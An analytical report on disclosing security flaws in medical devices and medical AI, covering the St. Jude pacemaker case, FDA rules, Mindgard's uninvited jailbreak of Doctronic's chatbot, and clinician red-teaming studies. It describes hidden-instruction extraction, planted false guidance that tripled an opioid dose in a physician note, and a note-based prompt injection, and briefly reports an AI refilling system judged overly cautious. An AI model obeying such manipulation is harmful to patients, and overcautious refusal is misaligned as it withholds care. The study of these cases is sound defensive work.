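Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016. Its founder, Carson Block, warned that tens of thousands of Americans were living with ticking time bombs, according to a Bloomberg story quoted by the blog Super Punch (2016). Shares of St. Jude, which had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott for $25 billion, fell by as much as 10% that day. St. Jude called the report false and misleading the next day (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*).

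Within a week, University of Michigan researchers had reviewed the report and concluded that it was flawed and didn't prove the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). In September St. Jude sued both firms for defamation. According to a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, a spokeswoman said the company wanted to hold accountable "those looking to profit by trying to frighten patients and caregivers".

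In October, experts hired by the defendants backed the claims. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalled in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that he also joined a team in Miami that independently validated some of the flaws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and ICS-CERT, a federal cybersecurity team, provided more important confirmation when they found vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter, a unit in the patient's home that passes data from the implant to the doctor. Abbott, which had just completed its purchase of St. Jude, released a first software update in January 2017. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, noted that Muddy Waters had predicted a recall or sales halt, but neither had happened.

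A recall followed on August 29, 2017, but patients did not need to have their pacemakers removed. Abbott offered new firmware, the software built into the device, for six pacemaker models. About 465,000 patients in the United States had one of these models, and the American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known harm to them from the flaws. An outside expert quoted in Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) said this was the first such recall to affect implanted devices.

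St. Jude was therefore wrong to deny that its devices had flaws. The Michigan researchers may still have been right that the original report did not prove the flaws existed. Green wrote his account after the recall, while the defamation suit was still going on.

### Whether St. Jude would have listened

Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, argued that only public pressure would make St. Jude act and that patients had a right to know about the risk. Some later evidence supports her. In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter criticizing St. Jude for failing to take proper account of an outside security review it had commissioned in 2014. If St. Jude had been slow to act on a review it commissioned itself, it might well have ignored a private report from MedSec.

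St. Jude could reply that MedSec never gave it the chance to respond to a private report. Its denials and lawsuit are poor evidence of how it would have treated one, because it was responding to a public accusation from people betting against its shares. MedSec could also have reported the flaws to the FDA or ICS-CERT, which investigated them once they were public.

MedSec seems to have been right that the devices were flawed, but it disclosed the flaws in the wrong way. It could have reported them to St. Jude privately, copied in the regulator and set a date for publication. If St. Jude had stalled, MedSec would have had a much better case for going public. The fee made matters worse, because it rewarded MedSec for alarming investors whether or not St. Jude fixed the pacemakers. A tester with that arrangement today would have trouble meeting the Justice Department's definition of good-faith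 research.

### How disclosure can hurt patients

People who learn of a flaw in their web browser can install an update at almost no risk, but a failed update can stop a pacemaker working. The FDA's August 2017 safety notice reported that earlier updates had completely disabled 0.003% of devices and erased the settings of 0.023%. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14 and erase the settings of about 107, while hackers were not known to have hurt any patients.

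The FDA therefore advised doctors to discuss the update's risks and benefits with patients at their next regular visit and decide for each patient. The update took about three minutes in a clinic, but Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FDA approves cybersecurity patch for vulnerable pacemakers* (2017) noted that some patients should have it where staff could provide temporary pacing. Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended removing the devices as a precaution, since surgery has its own risks.

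A warning can also lead patients to give up something that helps them. Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist at the University of Chicago, recommended that his patients unplug their Merlin@home units and said he would not implant St. Jude devices until the company had fixed the problems, according to the Muddy Waters report as republished by Hedge Fund Alpha. He was also MedSec's medical adviser and a board member. Unplugging the unit closes one route for an attacker but stops the doctor from receiving data from the patient's home. There seem to be no public figures on how many patients followed his advice. A similar warning about a chatbot that reminds people to take their pills could lead some of them to stop taking the pills.

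Withholding a warning also puts patients at risk, because they remain exposed to a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker may find it independently. St. Jude patients heard about the danger in August 2016 but had to wait 369 days for the pacemaker firmware. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to shorten that gap by releasing the warning and the fix together, or at least by giving doctors some advice to pass on. It can't remove the gap when a fix takes a year to build and test. In that case, patients probably need to hear early about anything they can safely do themselves, with the technical details published later.

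### The rules for device makers

The FDA issued *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) four months after the Muddy Waters report. That guidance still applies, and *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's guidance for companies seeking permission to sell a device, supplements it. Neither document is binding, but the 2016 guidance explains how the FDA enforces a binding reporting rule.

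A manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability first has to decide whether the risk to patients is "controlled" or "uncontrolled". It weighs how easily someone could exploit the flaw against how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. If the risk is acceptably low, the company can issue a routine update and generally doesn't have to report it. If the risk is too high, the company must report the matter to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce that duty, however, if four conditions are met:

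1. Nobody is known to have died or suffered a serious adverse event because of the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of it, the company tells customers, identifies any interim protections and has a plan for the repair.
3. Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that it has tested.
4. It belongs to an organization through which companies share information about such flaws, and passes on what it tells its customers.

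The 30- and 60-day periods are mainly conditions for being excused from reporting, though people often describe them as deadlines. A company that misses them still has to repair the flaw, since the FDA may treat a device with an uncontrolled risk as violating the law.

The guidance also sensibly states that neither the interim protection nor the final repair should add more risk than the original flaw. Disconnecting a device from the hospital's network is acceptable, for example, if the device works safely without it. A lasting workaround can count as the solution if it reduces the risk enough. That flexibility would suit prompt injection, because a manufacturer could remove the AI system's power to change a dose without changing the model.

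One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the St. Jude case. In it, a researcher finds that an unauthorized user could reprogram an implant because of a password fixed in its software, and the manufacturer distributes a tested emergency patch within 60 days. Abbott took about six times as long to deliver its pacemaker firmware, counting from the public report, so 60 days may be optimistic for implants.

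In 2022, Congress added firmer duties in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. It must also list the device's software components, which helps everyone identify products that contain a faulty one. The law requires patches for critical vulnerabilities "as soon as possible" but doesn't set a number of days. Many older devices are not covered, because the duties arise when a company applies to the FDA.

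The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which absorbed ICS-CERT, publishes advisories on flaws in medical devices. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* credits MedSec with finding the flaws and reports that a third-party security firm verified that the new firmware mitigated them. Advisories give hospitals a source of information other than the manufacturer or its critics. CISA can also mediate between a company and a researcher who doesn't trust it, but only the FDA can take action against the device.

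### Which medical AI products are covered

These duties apply only to medical devices, and the FDA doesn't classify all medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains an exemption for software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must use ordinary medical information, support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

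A program that lists treatments for kidney failure for a doctor, along with the guidelines behind the list, can qualify, but one that raises an alarm for sepsis can't, partly because the doctor has no time to check the basis for the alarm. The FDA has also decided not to enforce its rules where software offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

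Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers doesn't get this exemption. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose. The agency does leave some low-risk patient software alone under other policies.

Plenty of people ask general chatbots about insulin, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. This is largely because of their intended use, which, along with marketing, still determines the regulatory risk, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. A general chatbot and an insulin app could therefore give the same patient the same wrong dose, but only the app's maker would have duties to the FDA.

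Companies and hospitals have legal reporting duties. An outside tester generally has no such duty, but needs to know who can act on a flaw.

| Product | Example | FDA's position in 2026 | Who should get the tester's report | What the FDA requires next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated device | Software that looks for tumors in scans | Regulated | The manufacturer, then CISA or the FDA if it doesn't respond | The manufacturer must report an uncontrolled cybersecurity risk, unless it meets the four conditions |
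| Software that advises patients | An insulin-dose calculator | A device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for some low-risk products | The manufacturer, then CISA or the FDA | The same, where the FDA enforces its rules |
| Exempt decision support | A list of treatment options for a doctor | Not a device | The software company and the hospital using it | Nothing |
| General chatbot | A chatbot that answers questions on any subject | Outside its current oversight | The model provider, and the deployer if another company built the product | Nothing |

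Hospitals must also tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a regulated device may have contributed to a patient's death. If an AI assistant leaks patient records, federal privacy law can require the hospital to notify the people affected, even if the assistant is not a regulated device.

Even for a regulated device, the cybersecurity rules would cover only some of the flaws a red team finds. Suppose hidden text in a referral letter makes an AI device recommend ten times the right dose. This vulnerability could injure someone, so the 30-day and 60-day deadlines apply if the risk is uncontrolled. If the hidden text makes the device reveal another patient's records instead, the FDA's guidance doesn't count the leak as patient harm, and the repair is usually a routine update. If the device recommends the wrong dose in reply to an ordinary question, the patient is in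 as much danger as in the first case, but nobody has exploited anything, so the deadlines don't apply and the report belongs with the manufacturer's ordinary complaints.

### Generative AI

In practice, the rules barely apply to products built on language models. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive said that until the agency clarifies what it wants, many companies are staying with administrative tools and other uses that don't trigger device regulation.

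On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper doesn't change any policy. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely.

The FDA's discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. But it states that a device's manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even if another company developed the model inside it. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in such a model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also asked how to divide monitoring after the sale among manufacturers, clinicians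 and hospitals, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

For now, a tester who finds a dangerous flaw in an exempt tool or a general chatbot cannot cite an FDA timetable for fixing it. A hospital can partly make up for this by writing the 30- and 60-day deadlines into its contract with the software company and applying them to wrong answers as well as hacking.

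## An uninvited test of a medical chatbot: Mindgard and Doctronic

In January 2026 the London security firm Mindgard got a medical chatbot to recommend three times the usual dose of an opioid. The chatbot belonged to Doctronic, a New York startup that also runs a telehealth clinic and had not asked for the test. Three days earlier, Utah had announced that a Doctronic system would renew prescriptions for state residents. Mindgard didn't test the Utah system, and the two companies disagreed about how far the results applied to it.

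### What Utah allowed

American law normally leaves prescribing to licensed professionals. The Utah Office of AI Policy can arrange a temporary exception for an AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. All the parties had signed it by October 24, 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more.

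To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with a pharmacy database, and a chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health. The system can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, the legal category that includes opioids.

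The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list. The version attached to the agreement has 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Utah has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, in response to safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Under the agreement, physician review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah must check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in the first phase in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a check of only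 10% of cases. If that is correct, physicians will review about a tenth as many renewals in that phase as the agreement specifies.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew for clinical reasons, the physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. These physicians work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The figures come from ordinary patients, so they don't measure how the system responds to someone trying to deceive it.

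### What Mindgard got the chatbot to do

Mindgard tested Doctronic's free public chatbot, which gives health advice worldwide and can refer users to a physician for a video visit. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how the testers extracted nine sets of hidden instructions, about 60 pages in all, and got the chatbot to accept false medical guidance as genuine. Its answers then included a claim that regulators had suspended Covid vaccines, a recommendation to use methamphetamine for social withdrawal, and a 25-step procedure for making the drug. Mindgard withheld the procedure and admitted it couldn't judge whether the chemistry was right.

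The opioid result matters most for medicine. A tester posing as a patient with chronic back pain got the chatbot to recommend 30 milligrams of OxyContin every 12 hours, triple the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The dose then appeared in a SOAP note, the standard form doctors use to record a visit. Doctronic's software writes this note when a user asks to see a physician and sends it to the physician before the visit. Because the note presented the dose as the AI's own recommendation, a physician would have had no obvious way to tell that the patient had steered the chatbot to it.

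Doctronic also stores the note as medical history and adds it to the hidden instructions for the same user's later chats, so the inflated dose reappeared in a new chat without another attack. The original attack was a jailbreak, since the tester was typing into their own session. The stored note worked more like prompt injection, because Doctronic treated text from a patient as its own record in later chats.

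Mindgard published screenshots but no success rate, so readers can see that each failure happened but not how often the attack works.

### From the first test to publication

The dates below come from Mindgard's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 9 | | Mindgard starts testing and finds the flaws the same day |
| January 23 | 0 | Mindgard files a support ticket asking how to report flaws, then emails a help address. An employee asks for details, receives a PDF and replies that the internal team has it |
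| January 25 | 2 | An automated message tells Mindgard that its ticket is closed |
| January 27 | 4 | Mindgard replies that the flaws remain and that it intends to publish |
| January 29 | 6 | A second automated message closes the ticket again |
| March 3 | 39 | Mindgard publishes |

Mindgard caused the first 14 days of delay. After finding a way to put a dangerous opioid dose into a note for physicians, it waited that long to contact Doctronic and gave no reason for waiting.

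Doctronic then handled the report badly. Mindgard apparently found no published address for security reports, so it sent the details to customer support. An employee answered within the day and forwarded them, which is better than many companies do. The first closure may have been routine, since January 25 was a Sunday and the message was automated. The second is harder to excuse, because Mindgard had just warned the company that it would publish.

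Mindgard's timeline lists no further contact in the 33 days before publication, though a call to one of the founders would have taken a few minutes. Mindgard says it shared its findings with "the relevant parties" before publication, but the timeline doesn't mention the Utah AI office, an obvious party to tell because it could modify or cancel the pilot.

### How 39 days compares with custom

Security firms commonly give a company 90 days to patch a vulnerability. Trail of Bits sets this deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and publishes details 30 days after the patch. Black Duck also allows 90 days under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, with reminders on days 45 and 60. Under either policy, Doctronic would have had until April 23.

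Some firms publish sooner if a company doesn't cooperate. modzero's *Disclosure Policy* calls for immediate publication if a company ignores several messages in the first 14 days. KoreLogic's *Public Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication after 15 business days if the company is unresponsive or won't set a reasonable date for a repair. In this case, that would have been February 13. A Doctronic employee replied on the first day, so modzero's exception probably doesn't apply. KoreLogic's fits better, because Doctronic seems never to have offered a date.

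The April 2026 version of Mindgard's disclosure policy, which may be newer than the test, doesn't settle the matter. It sets a 90-day deadline in one place and sets publication at 30 days after the report in another. It also suggests bringing in an outside coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, when a company doesn't respond to at least three contact attempts over at least 30 days, but the timeline doesn't mention one.

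Mindgard's waiting times vary a good deal in practice. It gave OpenAI 22 days over the sexualized images from ChatGPT, but waited about seven months before publishing a flaw in the coding tool Cursor. Its policy lets it change the schedule at its sole discretion, so a company that receives a report can't be sure how long it has before publication.

Waiting until April probably wouldn't have produced a complete fix, because language models are generally vulnerable to this sort of manipulation. But Doctronic could have made smaller repairs fairly quickly, such as not adding old notes to new chats or marking every dose that had no source in the patient's records. Since Doctronic had closed the ticket twice, Mindgard was entitled to warn the public on March 3, though that doesn't settle whether it should also have published its prompts.

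### Whether the results apply to the Utah system

Doctronic doesn't deny that its public chatbot produced the unsafe text. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, argued in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah system is "structurally different from what was tested". It gets the patient's medication list from medical records, checks doses against outside databases and passes unusual cases to a physician. Pavelle said that text in a chat doesn't authorize a prescription, and that "I can convince a chatbot to say that red is green". He also told Axios that all of Doctronic's programs exclude controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains.

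Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his firm had no way to tell whether a separate version of the chatbot existed. This is a fair point about what an outsider can know, but it also means Mindgard had no evidence about how the Utah system would respond.

The agreement supports much of what Pavelle said. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the drug list and the dose, nobody can add OxyContin to the list or triple a prescription by talking to the chatbot. However, the agreement records what Doctronic promised to build, and nobody outside the company seems to have attacked the finished system and published the results.

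Fixed lists also can't settle whether a drug is still safe for a particular patient. The AI has to judge that from the patient's answers. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient who persuaded the chatbot to disregard an ulcer would be asking for a permitted drug at the usual dose, so the list wouldn't stop the renewal. Patients can lie to human doctors too, but a doctor who knows about an ulcer is presumably harder to talk into ignoring it. A useful test of the Utah system would report an ulcer and then try to persuade the chatbot to disregard it.

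Pavelle was less convincing when he stressed that Mindgard had manipulated only a single session, because the stored note carried the false dose into the same user's later chats. He was right that the attack didn't affect other users.

Mindgard also overstated its case. It claimed the same attack would work with any medication, but it hadn't tried to renew any drug on Utah's list. It also wrote that the refills would eventually have no oversight, but the agreement keeps a monthly review of 5% to 10% even in the last phase.

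Both companies had money at stake. Mindgard sells tools for testing AI systems, so an alarming result is good advertising, and Doctronic hopes to expand to other states. Nobody disputes the chatbot's answers, so Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason to be more careful with its claims about severity and about Utah than with its screenshots.

Flaws found in one version of a product are a good reason to test another version that may share its model or instructions. They don't prove that the other version fails, but a company can't dismiss them just by pointing out that the versions differ. Doctronic could have settled most of this argument in an afternoon by running Mindgard's prompts against a copy of the Utah system with an outside observer present. Pavelle said the system would reject the prompts, but he didn't cite such a test. Neither company seems to have announced a fix or a retest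 since March.

### The positions of the AI office and the medical board

Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it took the report seriously, considered independent red teaming valuable, and had known about such risks before the pilot began. About three months into the pilot, the office posted an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, physicians were still authorizing every request, and "hard stops" prevented the unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. It concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm "to typical users".

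That conclusion is reassuring about most patients, but Mindgard wasn't imitating typical users. The office reviewed the safeguards after reading the report, but didn't say in its update whether it had repeated the attack on the Utah system.

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter on April 20 recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that automatic renewals could keep people on outdated treatment for months or years. The letter doesn't mention Mindgard, and its objections would apply even if nobody could jailbreak the system.

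The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The physician review is also the best answer to Mindgard, because a manipulated renewal would still have needed a physician's approval. That protection weakens in the second phase, when the physician sees the renewal only after the pharmacy has it.

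Relations have since improved. The office and the board have formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. Utah has also widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic's pilot in October alongside those of three other companies.

### Permission and precautions

Nobody had authorized Mindgard to test the chatbot. Mindgard described its work as part of "a coordinated disclosure framework", but such a framework governs what testers do with their findings and can't authorize the testing itself. Mindgard therefore faced some of the same legal risk as the companies that OpenEvidence sued, though it had a much better claim to good faith. Pavelle has since said that Doctronic welcomes responsible disclosure, which is encouraging but doesn't specify what future testers may do.

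Mindgard set its own scope. It used an invented patient and accounts created for the research, and it says it didn't try to obtain drugs, open real patients' records or interfere with live clinical work. These sensible limits kept the risk to patients low.

Mindgard's report didn't mention a stop condition, and the test would have benefited from one. The opioid result was enough to prove that the chatbot would accept false clinical guidance. The procedure for making methamphetamine added little, and it left the testers with hazardous text they had to keep secret. If they had followed a rule to stop once they overcame one refusal, and not to ask for exact quantities, they would have gathered nearly the same evidence.

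### The note meant for a physician

The opioid note is the hardest part of the test to reconcile with Mindgard's stated limits. Mindgard's summary of its findings refers to notes that "are forwarded to a real doctor", and its testers asked for a referral to a virtual consultation. Mindgard's ethics statement says the testers didn't interfere with live clinical workflows or affect any real consultation. Mindgard doesn't say whether anyone booked a visit or whether a doctor received the note.

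If the testers stopped before booking, the note probably stayed in their own account and the ethics statement is accurate. In that case, Mindgard inferred from Doctronic's description of the service that a note would reach a doctor, and didn't observe it happen. If a physician did receive the note, the test entered a live workflow. Mindgard could have said in one sentence whether a physician received it.

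The harm would have been small in either case. The patient didn't exist, and Mindgard pointed out that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. But according to the chatbot's hidden instructions, a doctor is available within 10 to 15 minutes of a booking, so a fake visit could take a doctor away from a real patient. A doctor who trusted the note might also have recorded false information or reported the supposed patient for seeking drugs.

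Mindgard also asked whether a busy physician would notice the wrong dose, but it couldn't find out with an uninvited test. Doctronic advertises that its treatment plans match those of clinicians 99.2% of the time, and Mindgard reasonably worried that such a figure would make doctors less suspicious. Testing this would require sending false notes to doctors and seeing what they did. That would test people as well as software, and it would need the employer's agreement, a dummy patient and someone ready to step in before a prescription goes out. An outsider should stop when the software offers to contact a physician.

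### Whether to publish working prompts

Mindgard's post included much of the wording its testers had used. It left out the drug-making procedure but reproduced the false notices that had misled the chatbot, including an invented press release in the name of Utah's AI office. It clearly labeled the notices as fabricated. According to Axios, the researchers said the flaws were still present when the report came out.

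There are decent arguments for publishing this much. Other researchers can check the result, which matters when the firm behind it has something to sell. Doctronic had closed the same ticket twice and might have ignored a vague warning. Pavelle himself said that the AI community already understood this kind of manipulation well, and Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such targets some of the easiest he had ever broken. A capable attacker could probably have manipulated the chatbot without Mindgard's help.

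Because Mindgard published its prompts word for word, people without the skill to write them could copy and paste them. The people most likely to misuse a medical chatbot include patients who want a drug they shouldn't have, and few of them are security specialists. Patients and doctors needed to know that the chatbot could be wrong about doses and that a user could influence the note, but they didn't need the exact prompts. Mindgard had shared its report with Axios in advance, and it could have given the prompts to an independent researcher to confirm the result before publication.

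Mindgard was justified in publishing the warning, but not in publishing the full working text of the attack while the flaws were still open. It could have described the type of attack, shown the unsafe answers and held back the wording until Doctronic had made at least a partial repair, or until a fixed later date if it made none. Mindgard's policy promises "enough technical detail to demonstrate the issue", but screenshots with the key passages blacked out would have satisfied that.

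### What a named contact would have changed

Other firms have policies for reporting to a company that lists no contact. Under MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, staff try a few standard addresses, such as "security@" and "support@", and send no details until both sides have agreed on a secure channel. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, the firm tries similar addresses but includes the relevant information in the first message. MDSec's approach is safer for a jailbreak, since a general support inbox may be open to many employees and contractors. Mindgard first asked Doctronic for a preferred method, as MDSec would, but sent its PDF when a support employee asked for more information.

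A named security contact at Doctronic would probably have prevented the automatic closures, and might have got Mindgard an answer about the Utah system before publication instead of through reporters, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a repair. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw that Mindgard reported to Cursor's published security address on December 15, 2025. An automation failure kept the report from reaching Cursor's bounty program. After Mindgard resubmitted it, the program rejected it as out of scope, then reopened it and confirmed the flaw. Mindgard got no answer to its later requests for updates and published in July 2026.

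A contact is therefore useful only if the company commits to handling the reports it receives. The company could promise that a person will reply within three business days, that it will give a reason for closing any report, and that a report still unanswered after two weeks will go to a senior manager. A small startup would need little more than an email address and somebody's time to do this.

### What the state agreement could have required

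Utah was in a better position than any outside tester to demand this, because Doctronic needed its permission to operate. Under the agreement, Doctronic must report monthly on renewals, refusals and complaints, tell the office about any patient harm it learns of, and keep its testing environments separate from its production systems. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to undergo outside adversarial testing, provide a contact for researchers or forward vulnerability reports. Mindgard's PDF was arguably not a "user complaint", so Doctronic may have had no duty to show it to the state.

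The agreement also excludes Doctronic's other services, including the public chatbot. This exclusion makes sense for a legal waiver, because Utah didn't want to excuse the rest of the company's business, but it is a poor limit on safety reports. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) noted that a button at the top of Doctronic's website takes Utah residents to the renewal service. The two products may also share a model or instructions. Doctronic should have to report any flaw in a shared part, whichever product a tester found it in.

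A testing clause could have required an independent red team to attack a copy of the Utah system, with invented patients and a dummy pharmacy, before each phase and after any major change to the model. The team would have answered the question that Garraghan couldn't, giving the state evidence beyond the company's assurances. Doctronic told Axios that it already conducts adversarial testing, so the clause would mainly have added an independent tester and a duty to share the results.

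Utah can still add such a clause without negotiating a new agreement, because Doctronic has to follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office". The office can also end the arrangement at any time for any reason. The state couldn't authorize an attack on the pharmacy database or the identity-checking service, which belong to other companies, so the test copy would need stand-ins for both. The best time to add the clause is before the second phase, while a physician still sees each renewal before the pharmacy does.

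## Invited testing of medical AI by clinicians

Mindgard, a security firm, could tell that three times the usual dose of an opioid was dangerous, but most medical answers are harder for such a firm to judge. Organizers who plan a test can recruit clinicians to write realistic questions and assess the replies. They can also decide beforehand whose data the testers may use and what to publish.

### A workshop for well-meaning users

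On August 15, 2024, 46 people at a conference on machine learning in healthcare spent about two hours looking for harmful answers from language models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 of the participants had a clinical background. The organizers formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert alongside people from computing or engineering.

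The groups could question OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. OpenAI supplied accounts for the event, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center, ran the downloadable models on its own portal.

The main rule was to assume that the user means well. A clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group wrote questions that might come up in it. Participants reported any answer that could plausibly harm a patient, then tried small changes in wording to see whether the problem went away. This approach is suited to finding the ordinary dosing mistakes that security bounties tend to exclude.

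The groups found 32 prompts that produced harmful answers. One group asked GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon seeing a 79-year-old woman with knee pain and pain shooting down her leg. It favored a knee replacement, although her symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa. Another group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. This trick question stretches the rule about well-meaning users, but a tired doctor could easily attach the wrong file.

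The organizers sorted the failures into types only after reading them. Hallucinations and misread images were the most common, with six each. Incorrect medical knowledge and "anchoring" (fixating on a misleading detail) had five each. Choosing the types afterwards was sensible for a first exploration, but it makes the counts hard to compare with another workshop's.

Participants recorded only failures, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 32 prompts. GPT-4o accounted for 18 of them, but participants also used it the most.

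### The same questions months later

The organizers retried every prompt two to four months after the workshop. Of the 37 failures they could retest, counted separately for each model, 27 recurred. GPT-4o repeated 12 of 17 and Mistral 7B three of six.

Balazadeh and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of language models change over time. OpenAI could update GPT-4o at any time, which may well explain some of the change in its results. Updates are a poor explanation for the change in Mistral 7B, because a downloaded model stays the same until somebody replaces it. Chance seems likelier there, and the published results don't include the number of attempts per prompt, so a failure that didn't recur may not have been fixed.

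Many of the failures participants found in one model also appeared in others, in 45 of 77 retries across the four models. This supports Longpre and Appel's advice to report a flaw to more than one company.

### The US military's pilot

The US Defense Department held a much larger exercise in fall 2024. More than 200 people, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models on two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

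The department's Chief Digital and AI Office ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) gives the fullest account of the rules. Participants volunteered, remained anonymous and used fictional cases instead of real patient data. Reviewers inside and outside the department examined the plan before the exercise began. The office had offered a financial bounty in an earlier exercise that spring, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

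Officials disclosed little about the results. They told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but didn't say which patients it affected or how badly. They also withheld the names of the models, saying the organizers had masked them to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers, but not to keep them secret afterwards, when other hospitals may be thinking of buying the same models.

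The total of 800 is hard to interpret because it includes potential problems, may contain duplicates, and was reported without the number of attempts. The department also promised test datasets for evaluating future products and a playbook for other military offices, which would be more useful than the total.

A year later, the Defense Health Agency tried out an AI tool that records appointments and drafts the notes. About 400 providers at four sites had access to it, and the agency introduced it worldwide in 2026. The agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) credits the worldwide introduction to the success of that trial and doesn't mention the red-teaming exercise, so it is unclear whether the 800 findings influenced the tool.

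### Automated attacks

Gathering 200 clinicians every time a provider updates its model would be impractical. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used AI agents for most of the attacks instead. They call the method dynamic red-teaming because the agents adapt their attacks to the model's answers. They tested 15 models in four areas, apparently without an invitation from the companies. Most of the models were from 2025.

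| Area | Test | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Agents altered exam questions that the model had answered correctly | The median model got 94% of them wrong |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would breach patient privacy | Models complied with 86%, or 67% when told to follow privacy law |
| Bias | 415 clinical questions with an added cue, such as a senior doctor's opinion, or a changed description of the patient | Added cues changed 81% of answers, and a different patient identity changed 24% |
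| Hallucination | 131 questions that had misled older models | 74% of answers contained errors, though the breakdown by type of model implies about 67% |

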